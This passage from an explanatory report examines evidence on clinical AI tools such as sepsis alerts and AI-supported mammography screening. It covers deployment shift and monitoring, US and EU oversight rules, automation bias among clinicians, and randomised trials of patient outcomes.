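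Training a model at the hospital that will use it doesn't protect it from later changes there. The replicas in the ageing experiment were trained at the same hospital where they later failed. A hospital can retrain repeatedly, but new records may contain the effects of old alerts, and basic questions about when and how to retrain remain open. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) lists among these the number of new cases needed, the effect on bias and the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier learning as it learns something new.

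In some cases it takes less work to choose inputs that are less likely to change. A developer in 2010 who left out diagnosis codes would have lost very little accuracy and avoided most of the neural network's decline. But it is hard to know in advance which inputs will change.

### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals have to notice a shift before they can correct for it, and many don't check for one. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with plans for surveillance after deployment, according to a study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025).

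Even a hospital that checks its alert's sensitivity needs time to gather enough cases. Michigan recorded 1,345 encounters with sepsis in the four months of the version 2 study, or about 235 every three weeks. With 235 cases, the held-out guarantee has a margin of nearly nine percentage points on sensitivity. In spring 2020, the number of alerts rose by 43% in less time than a large hospital would need to measure a moderate drop in sensitivity.

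The labels used for monitoring can also mislead. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call the actions clinicians take in response to a prediction to prevent the predicted outcome "confounding medical interventions". If a model correctly warns about 100 patients and doctors prevent the outcome in 30 of them, the records will contain 70 correct alerts and 30 apparent false alarms.

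Sepsis alerts can produce the opposite error, because the cultures and antibiotics they prompt count towards the Sepsis-3 label. Running a model silently avoids both errors. But hospitals that already rely on an alert can't easily hide it, which is why Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't silence both versions of Epic's model for their comparison.

A developer who writes a plan must at least decide what would count as a problem. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with quarterly reviews. It requires a new validation if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. However, a quarterly review could have missed the first wave of COVID-19 for weeks. The 10% rule is also ambiguous. A fall in sepsis from 4.1% to 3.6% would trigger it if it means a relative change, but if it means percentage points,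 even the disappearance of sepsis would not. The AUROC floor would also fail to catch the harm from the radiotherapy model, because that model's AUROC rises as patients die.

For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch can mislead, because other policies may change at the same time. They think the best test is a trial that randomises access to the model, as Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues had suggested for pneumonia.

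### Planned updates and frozen models

The FDA calls a list of changes proposed in advance a "predetermined change control plan". Once the agency has accepted a plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new review for each change in it but should document each one, according to the guidance quoted in *SMART*. A developer could use such a plan to refit a model every year.

These plans suit changes that a developer can foresee, such as a new edition of the diagnosis codes. A plan written in 2019 would probably not have mentioned a pandemic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also object that the monitoring described in the FDA's guiding principles, like that recommended by the European Medicines Agency, seems to focus on predictive performance. A manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and still refit a model to outcomes caused by the model's own harmful advice.

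Freezing a model avoids that danger and, as the industry correctly argues in defending locked software, keeps the model from drifting. But the meaning of the model's output can still change. The neural network in the ageing experiment had the same weights in 2019 as in 2010, yet its predictions had become nearly worthless.

Freezing a model does make a sudden change easier to diagnose. If a frozen model starts sending far more alerts, the cause must lie in the patients, the records or the software that connects them to the model. Staff still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. This spared nurses the false alarms, but they also lost any correct warnings the model was still giving.

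## Does a clinician who reviews the advice catch its errors?

When a clinical decision tool is found to make mistakes, its maker often replies that the software only advises and a clinician decides. Optum made a similar argument about its care management algorithm, calling the doctor's knowledge of the patient the most important factor. If clinicians reliably caught bad advice, many of the faults in these tools would do little harm. American and European rules both rely on clinicians to catch it, though in different ways.

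### The US exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now interprets the exemption. Software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
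- It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The condition about independent review is the legal version of the makers' reply. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by explaining in plain language which inputs the software uses, how they built it, what data they relied on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing.

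One of the agency's examples is a model that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 labelled cases from ten clinical sites. Despite the size of its training set, it remains a regulated device because doctors can't tell which facts it uses, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

Watson for Oncology displayed studies to its users, but its ranking came from doctors in New York. A user who read the studies carefully would still not have reviewed the basis for the ranking.

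Sepsis alerts don't qualify for the exemption. The FDA's guidance lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. The agency is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Clinicians may follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them, and the FDA expects both errors to be more common under time pressure. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows that the FDA doesn't exempt this kind of tool just because a clinician makes the final decision.

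The FDA has relaxed its position on other software since 2022. Its earlier guidance required a list of options, so software that recommended only one treatment couldn't qualify. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. The change may also make review harder, since a list at least reminds the doctor that there are alternatives.

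The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions changed less. In 2022 the agency excluded them under the condition about recommendations, and it now excludes them under the one about independent review, with much the same result. It made these revisions without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual.

Under the exemption, a developer has to make review possible but usually doesn't have to show that clinicians catch errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

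### The European duty of human oversight

In the US, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review its advice, whereas in the EU, human oversight is an extra duty for products that are already regulated. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

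The duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A sepsis alert that a private hospital installs in 2027 and never redesigns might therefore never come under the duty.

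MedTech Europe (2026), an industry body, had lobbied unsuccessfully for medical AI to be regulated only under the existing device rules. The timetable may still change, however. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make those rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

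Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians could correct for a biased model. Clinicians read descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two of the patients without AI as a baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). For others, they saw predictions from a standard model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

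The standard model's predictions and explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy 4.4 percentage points above their baseline without AI. The biased model's predictions lowered it to 11.3 points below that baseline, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023).

If the gain and the loss carried over to practice, clinicians would still do better on average with the model than without it, as long as it was biased against fewer than about 28% of patients. But the patients it was biased against would be worse off than without it.

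Explanations didn't solve the problem, even though they showed what was wrong. For some patients over 80, they showed that the model was using low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The accuracy of clinicians who saw these explanations still didn't recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This is a problem for the FDA's condition about independent review, because these clinicians could see part of the basis for the prediction.

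Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

A more recent trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from AI errors. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult a language model. For about half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases.

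KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar notice from a Saudi university, reports that physicians who received the faulty advice were 14 points less accurate than the comparison group. The notice describes that group as "unassisted", but its members had error-free AI advice, so some of the gap may come from the help that advice gave them. Everyone in the trial had taken the course on AI, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It does show that trained physicians could still be misled, even when they chose whether to consult the AI and weren't under the pressure of a ward. That is a reason to doubt how much the European requirement about awareness will achieve.

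The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
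|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The table doesn't show how they would have done alone, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from tools that hospitals use. The radiologists would also have had more reason to be careful with real patients.

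Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, does include a baseline without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below that baseline. But people may not be especially gullible about machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly whether the researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert.

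### Missing prompts and false alarms

A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be much smaller. But a similar effect would be dangerous with sepsis alerts. Version 1 of Epic's model failed to flag two-thirds of the septic patients at Michigan, and a doctor who was reassured by the lack of an alert would have been slower to suspect sepsis in them.

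False alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so few alerts are real. At Michigan, about 13% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. A nurse who dismissed every flag without looking would be right about 87% of the time, which would reinforce the habit.

The cost falls on the septic patients whom the alert did flag:

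sepsis cases caught through the alert = sensitivity × share of true alerts that staff act on

If staff acted on half of the true alerts, the effective sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%, although it would still be 60% in a test of the model alone. The loss would be smaller if staff dismissed mostly false alerts. But they would be most likely to act on alerts about patients who already looked septic, and those patients need the alert least.

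Overreliance and alert fatigue can occur in the same hospital. Staff may come to trust a tool that is usually right and ignore one that is usually wrong. Both responses are reasonable given the tools' track records, but a track record is a poor guide to whether the advice about a particular patient is correct. Making a tool more accurate could make its remaining errors harder to catch, because clinicians would have less reason to check.

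### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can catch an error only if they can do at least part of the task without the tool. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues raised the concern that regular use of AI erodes this ability. They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

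The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. All 19 doctors were experienced, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study can't establish that the software caused the drop, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after the software was introduced may have differed from earlier patients, for example if doctors preferred to use the software on people at higher risk. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez notes that a change in behaviour or in how the centres organised their work, rather than a loss of skill, could have caused the drop.

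Sánchez searched four databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study that directly measured such a loss. One person selected the studies, so the search may have missed some. The Polish result is a warning that needs replication. If other studies confirm it, staff at hospitals that pause a faulty tool, as Michigan did in 2020, could be less able to work without it than they were before the hospital installed it.

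### Reviewers who did filter errors

Clinicians reject some of a tool's recommendations. The oncologists in Bangkok who reviewed Watson's options without knowing their source rejected about a quarter of them, including the bevacizumab option. In the American breast cancer study, seeing Watson's advice made novices agree with it more often but didn't change how often experts did, so the experts seem to have judged the cases for themselves. Doctronic's physicians disagreed with 9% of its AI's recommendations to renew prescriptions.

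These reviewers had advantages that a doctor on a busy ward may lack. The Bangkok panel assessed treatments on paper and could compare each one with another option. Doctronic's physicians had the specific job of checking the AI.

A trial in ordinary care is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance from the notes of those who didn't. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. This doesn't show that they caught its errors, though, because the notes would also look alike if physicians ignored all the advice, right or wrong.

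Clinicians can also make errors by ignoring good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why physicians with access scored lower than the model alone. They may have written poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

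Whether review reduces errors therefore depends on both kinds of mistake a reviewer can make. Let e be the share of the tool's advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right advice that the reviewer replaces with something wrong. Then

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

A tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review helps. Consider a hypothetical reviewer who corrects half of the wrong advice but changes 3% of the right advice to wrong advice. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 12.4%. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 5.35%. A hospital might still want the review if the errors it corrected were the most dangerous ones.

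### Errors that don't show in a single case

How easily a clinician can catch an error also depends on what the error looks like from the bedside.

| Error | What the clinician sees | Can they catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that could make a patient's bleeding fatal | A recommendation that conflicts with a known fact about the patient | Usually, if they know the drug |
| A plausible but wrong diagnosis | An answer that fits much of the evidence | Only by working through the case themselves |
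| No alert for a patient with sepsis | Nothing | Only if they already suspect sepsis |
| Risk scores that are too high throughout the hospital | A normal-looking score | Hardly ever |
| Scores that are too low for one group of patients | A normal-looking score | Hardly ever |

Doctors can't easily notice that a tool's scores are too high, because patients often have the less likely outcome even when the score is correct. Suppose a tool estimates a 20% risk of sepsis for patients whose true risk is 11%. A doctor who relies on the score would expect four cases among 20 such patients but see about two, on average. Even if the score were correct, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer. The doctor would therefore have no good reason to suspect the tool, even if they remembered all 20 patients and their scores.

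Bias against a group is even harder to see, because finding it requires comparing patients across groups. Doctors who used Optum's algorithm could not have discovered the racial gap in its scores by examining any single patient, and their judgement did little to correct it.

A hospital has to count results across many patients to catch errors like these. Sánchez suggests that hospitals also track how often clinicians override a tool and test how well clinicians work without it, but nobody has shown that either measure makes patients safer.

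Relying on the clinician to catch errors also affects who takes the blame. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has now received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. It seems unfair to hold a doctor responsible for an error that only an audit of thousands of patients could have revealed.

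## Which supervised tools have helped patients, and what was done besides training?

Clinicians miss some of a tool's errors, but patients may still do better with the tool than without it. The best evidence that they do comes from trials that randomize whether a patient's clinicians see the model's output. Such trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of machine-learning sepsis alerts, found that only three of 11 studies had measured clinical outcomes.

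### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The largest trial of a supervised tool in cancer screening took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, tested an alternative in which software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after a first look at the unmarked images.

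The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
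| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI than without it, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with or without the software, so the new procedure very probably caused the extra detections.

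The result for cancers found between screenings is weaker. These cancers tend to be more dangerous, so their number is an important test of a screening programme. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The ecancer headline *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the evidence, since Gommers and colleagues report the differences in aggressive and advanced cancers only descriptively.

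Most of the gain in sensitivity also comes from the extra detections. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or diagnosed between screenings. If the AI group had also had 93 cancers diagnosed between screenings, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78%.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. The other 65 probably include some that would have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, though about half of those were high grade. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many of the 65 were found early.

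Transpara may have done well partly because of its labels. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and based the labels for more than 10,000 cancers on biopsies. They also marked cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed. A model trained on those images can learn to find cancers that no radiologist suspected at the time, whereas patients are usually labeled as having sepsis only if a doctor suspected an infection.

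The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A clinic with other equipment or less experienced staff would need its own test.

### A randomised sepsis alert in Cleveland

The most surprising success was version 1 of Epic's sepsis alert, which did so badly at Michigan. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested it in its main emergency department in 2019. MetroHealth describes the software as Epic's, and the lead researcher's slides, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), list the model type as penalised logistic regression, which only version 1 used.

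The hospital first ran the alert silently for nine months and checked it against an outcome the staff cared about, death or a three-day stay in intensive care among patients with a suspected infection. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity was 89.5% and specificity was 68.4%. These figures aren't comparable with Michigan's because the outcome was different and the test covered only the emergency department. During the silent run, the alert came before antibiotics 53.6% of the time, so there was some room to speed up treatment.

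The team then split patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID numbers. In one group, an alert put a flag on the department's tracking screen and notified a pharmacist. In the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results, and the slides add the number of deaths.

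| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 285 | 313 |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.039 and p = 0.011), but the difference in deaths could be (p = 0.086). About 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so the alert seems to have made treatment faster without making it more common.

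This is good evidence that the alert and the pharmacist together helped patients in this department, but the trial was small and covered only one department. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, the team writes that after five months it seemed unethical to withhold the system from anyone. Trials that end because the results look good tend to overstate the benefit. The hospital would have needed about 800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 8.0% to 4.6%.

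### Lower death rates without random assignment

Two better-known sepsis alerts have been linked to fewer deaths in much larger studies, but neither study assigned patients at random.

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, or TREWS, monitored about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. After adjustment, deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose clinicians responded later or not at all. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because of this comparison. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or when the shift is well staffed. The sickest patients die more often, but a well-staffed ward probably saves more of them, so it is hard to tell whether the true effect is larger or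 smaller than 18.7%.

Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, add that the study had no comparison group without TREWS. They also cite criticism that the analyses excluded false detections and patients who received antibiotics before the alert. The study is better evidence that a prompt response matters than that TREWS saves lives.

COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, has somewhat stronger support. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared septic patients at two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER's launch, with 5,065 patients from the 23 months before and 1,152 from the five months after. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, or 22 more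 patients.

That estimate depends heavily on a forecast. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points, or about nine deaths. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical model that predicted a rise in deaths, based on the season, the number of patients, how ill they were and other factors. The adjustment is reasonable because the months after the launch were mostly winter, when septic patients tend to do worse. But if the model predicted too many deaths, the estimate overstates the benefit.

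The sepsis label could also have made the results look better. To count as septic, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Winter infections may explain the increase, but the alert may also have added milder cases. The two groups had similar organ-failure scores and lactate levels when they became septic, which is some evidence that it didn't. The before-and-after study of Epic's model is open to the same problem.

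Faster antibiotics probably can't account for all 22 lives saved. The share of patients who got them on time was only 1.8 percentage points higher than expected, or at most 21 extra patients, and most of them would have survived anyway. Fluid treatment improved more, with a rate of 59.3% compared with an expected 53.9%, and some patients may have had antibiotics earlier within the permitted time. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two departments.

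A randomised trial would settle the question, but it would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group to detect a fall in the death rate from 11.4% to 9.5%. These two departments would take almost three years to see that many.

### Trials that found little or no effect on deaths

Most randomised trials of other sepsis tools have found better care but no clear reduction in deaths. In a trial in Thailand, 68% of septic patients in the group with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested automatic pages that reminded staff about overdue steps in treatment. Staff completed all the recommended steps in 22.7% of cases with the pages and 17.1% without them, but the death rates were 8.4% and 8.3%.

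A more recent trial in San Diego gave doctors feedback from a language model on how they had treated sepsis. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers randomised 66 emergency physicians between December 2024 and July 2025. Compliance with the SEP-1 measure was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena, but the feedback had no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or deaths within 30 days. With 301 patients, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on deaths.

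The largest of these trials is also the hardest to interpret. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* covers 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Every ward began with a silent alert, and the researchers randomly chose when each ward's staff would start to see it. In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it, according to Critical Care Reviews. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). This design needs some adjustment because most patients with a visible alert came later, and the trial ran through the first waves of COVID-19, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one visible in the raw figures.

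Outside sepsis, the multicentre randomised trial in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* found fewer deaths when software warned doctors about patients with high-risk heart traces. Among those patients, 0.2% died of cardiac causes when doctors got the warning and 2.4% when they didn't. The hazard ratio was 0.07, but its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.56, so the true benefit could be much smaller. Doctors gave more intensive care to the patients they had been warned about, which may explain the difference.

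### Was it the model or the workflow?

In Cleveland, much of the benefit probably came from how the hospital used the alert. The median time between a doctor ordering antibiotics and the patient receiving them fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4 hours. A pharmacist who knows about the patient can get an ordered drug to them faster, which a sepsis score can't do by itself. This 0.3-hour reduction could be a large part of the 0.7 hours saved overall, though medians don't add up exactly.

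The Saudi trial supports the same view, because its alert used the quick SOFA score, which counts three bedside signs, so any benefit came without a machine-learning model. The MetroHealth team gives most of the credit to "process and people".

Still, a workflow depends on a model that can pick the right patients. If MetroHealth had flagged patients at random, its pharmacists would have spent most of their time on people without an infection. Tarabichi compares the alert with several simple scores, which all had lower sensitivity or much lower specificity for the same outcomes. The figures for the simple scores came from a different study, however, so the comparison is only approximate.

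Tarabichi also argues that testing a model in isolation ignores the judgement of the doctors who use it. The Michigan study measured how well version 1 found sepsis on its own, while the Cleveland trial measured whether staff did better using it. Both results can be right, since even a mediocre alert can speed up treatment.

The evidence that the model itself helped is stronger for mammography. The main workflow change was removing the second reader from about 90% of examinations, which on its own should have made screening worse. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Yet screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the group with two readers. The software's scores and marks must have more than made up for the missing reader.

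None of the sepsis trials can separate the model's effect from the pharmacist's. That would take a trial with three groups: usual care, a pharmacist alerted by a simple rule, and a pharmacist alerted by the trained model. If patients in the last two groups did equally well, the hospital could do without the model.

### What the successful teams added to training

The three teams with the most detailed accounts did a lot of work that training doesn't include.

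| | Swedish mammography | MetroHealth | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Cancer confirmed by biopsy | Sepsis diagnosis plus a sepsis order or completed nursing form | Onset of sepsis within four hours |
| Test before launch | Studies of old mammograms | Nine months of silent running | Silent running, with physicians reviewing the alerts |
| Threshold | Top 10% of scores get two readers | Score of 5 | Set for 80% sensitivity |
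| Who sees the output | Radiologists | Emergency staff and a pharmacist | The patient's nurse |
| What they do | Read the images, then check the marked areas | Start a standard sepsis response | Record a response and alert the doctor if needed |
| Follow-up | Safety analysis after 80,000 women | Review of the data every two weeks | Accuracy checks every two weeks |

MetroHealth used a model trained on Epic's label, and the hospital made up for some of the label's weaknesses by testing the model against a different outcome.

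The San Diego team designed COMPOSER to limit the number of alerts. It labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data are too different from its training examples, which reduced false alarms by 75% in earlier work. It also sends no alert if staff have already started sepsis treatment. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and responded to all but 5.9% of them. In more than half of cases, they chose the option to notify a doctor immediately.

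MetroHealth decided not to show staff the score, so they saw either a flag or nothing. This prevents doctors from reading a poorly calibrated score as a probability, but it also makes a patient just above the threshold look the same as one in extreme danger.

### A sequence of checks

A hospital can combine these steps into a sequence. Each check can find faults that the earlier ones can't.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
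|---|---|---|
| Compare the labels with a second outcome or with chart reviews | A proxy target or label bias | Anything that goes wrong in use |
| Test the model on recent local patients | Poor accuracy at this hospital, or an unsuitable threshold | Faults in labels that the test shares |
| Run the model silently | Missing data, late alerts and too many alerts | How staff will respond |
| Show the output for a random half of patients | Whether patients benefit, including the effects of ignored alerts and overreliance | Rare harms, or harm to a small group |
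| Monitor inputs, alerts, treatment and outcomes | Deployment shift, or staff losing interest | Slow changes, or harm that the model's own influence hides |

Each hospital has to test the tool locally before choosing a threshold, because the right threshold can differ widely between hospitals, as Wong, Currey and colleagues found for version 2 of Epic's alert.

Silent running tests the model using only the data that have arrived at the time, which a test on old records may not do. For example, a laboratory result in the final record may not have been available when the alert would have fired. Silent running is also the last good chance to measure accuracy before the alerts start to change treatment.

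A randomised launch can be cheap. MetroHealth had limited resources for a new programme and wanted a proper comparison group, so it divided patients by ID number, which required no extra staff. Hospitals that can't divide patients this way can switch on the alert ward by ward in random order, as in Saudi Arabia.

The follow-up also needs a clear rule for when to stop. Before the Swedish trial began, its researchers decided that screening in the AI group had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. At the safety analysis, it had found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the other group. But the rule was rather lenient, because the AI group could have missed 40% of the cancers that two radiologists would have found and still passed.

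COMPOSER's team tracks the median of every input and has a plan to retrain the model if its accuracy falls below a set level. Checking medians should catch a change in a laboratory's units of measurement, but it could miss a change in why doctors order a test.

### How many hospitals check their models

Many hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them on their own patients' data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most of them from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals reported their own testing, and a "test" could mean anything from a quick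 comparison to nine months of running the model without showing clinicians its output, so the share that did thorough checks is probably lower.

Faults found after a device goes on sale can lead to a recall. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. A longer trial before launch might have caught some of these faults.

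The other 94% of devices may also have faults, because a device is recalled only after somebody notices a problem. Users will soon complain about a device that crashes or gives an impossible measurement, but one that scores a group of patients slightly too low could stay in use for years at a hospital that never tests for bias.

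## Do language models taught by physicians fail in the same ways?

A sepsis alert gives one number for one condition, but a language model can answer almost any medical question in prose. Developers often have physicians write or grade its answers, much as IBM had oncologists rank treatments for Watson. Some faults of the older tools have reappeared in these models, but the comparison has limits, partly because developers build them with more than supervised training.

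### How developers train a medical language model

A developer usually starts by training the model to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is

loss = −ln(probability given to the word that came next)

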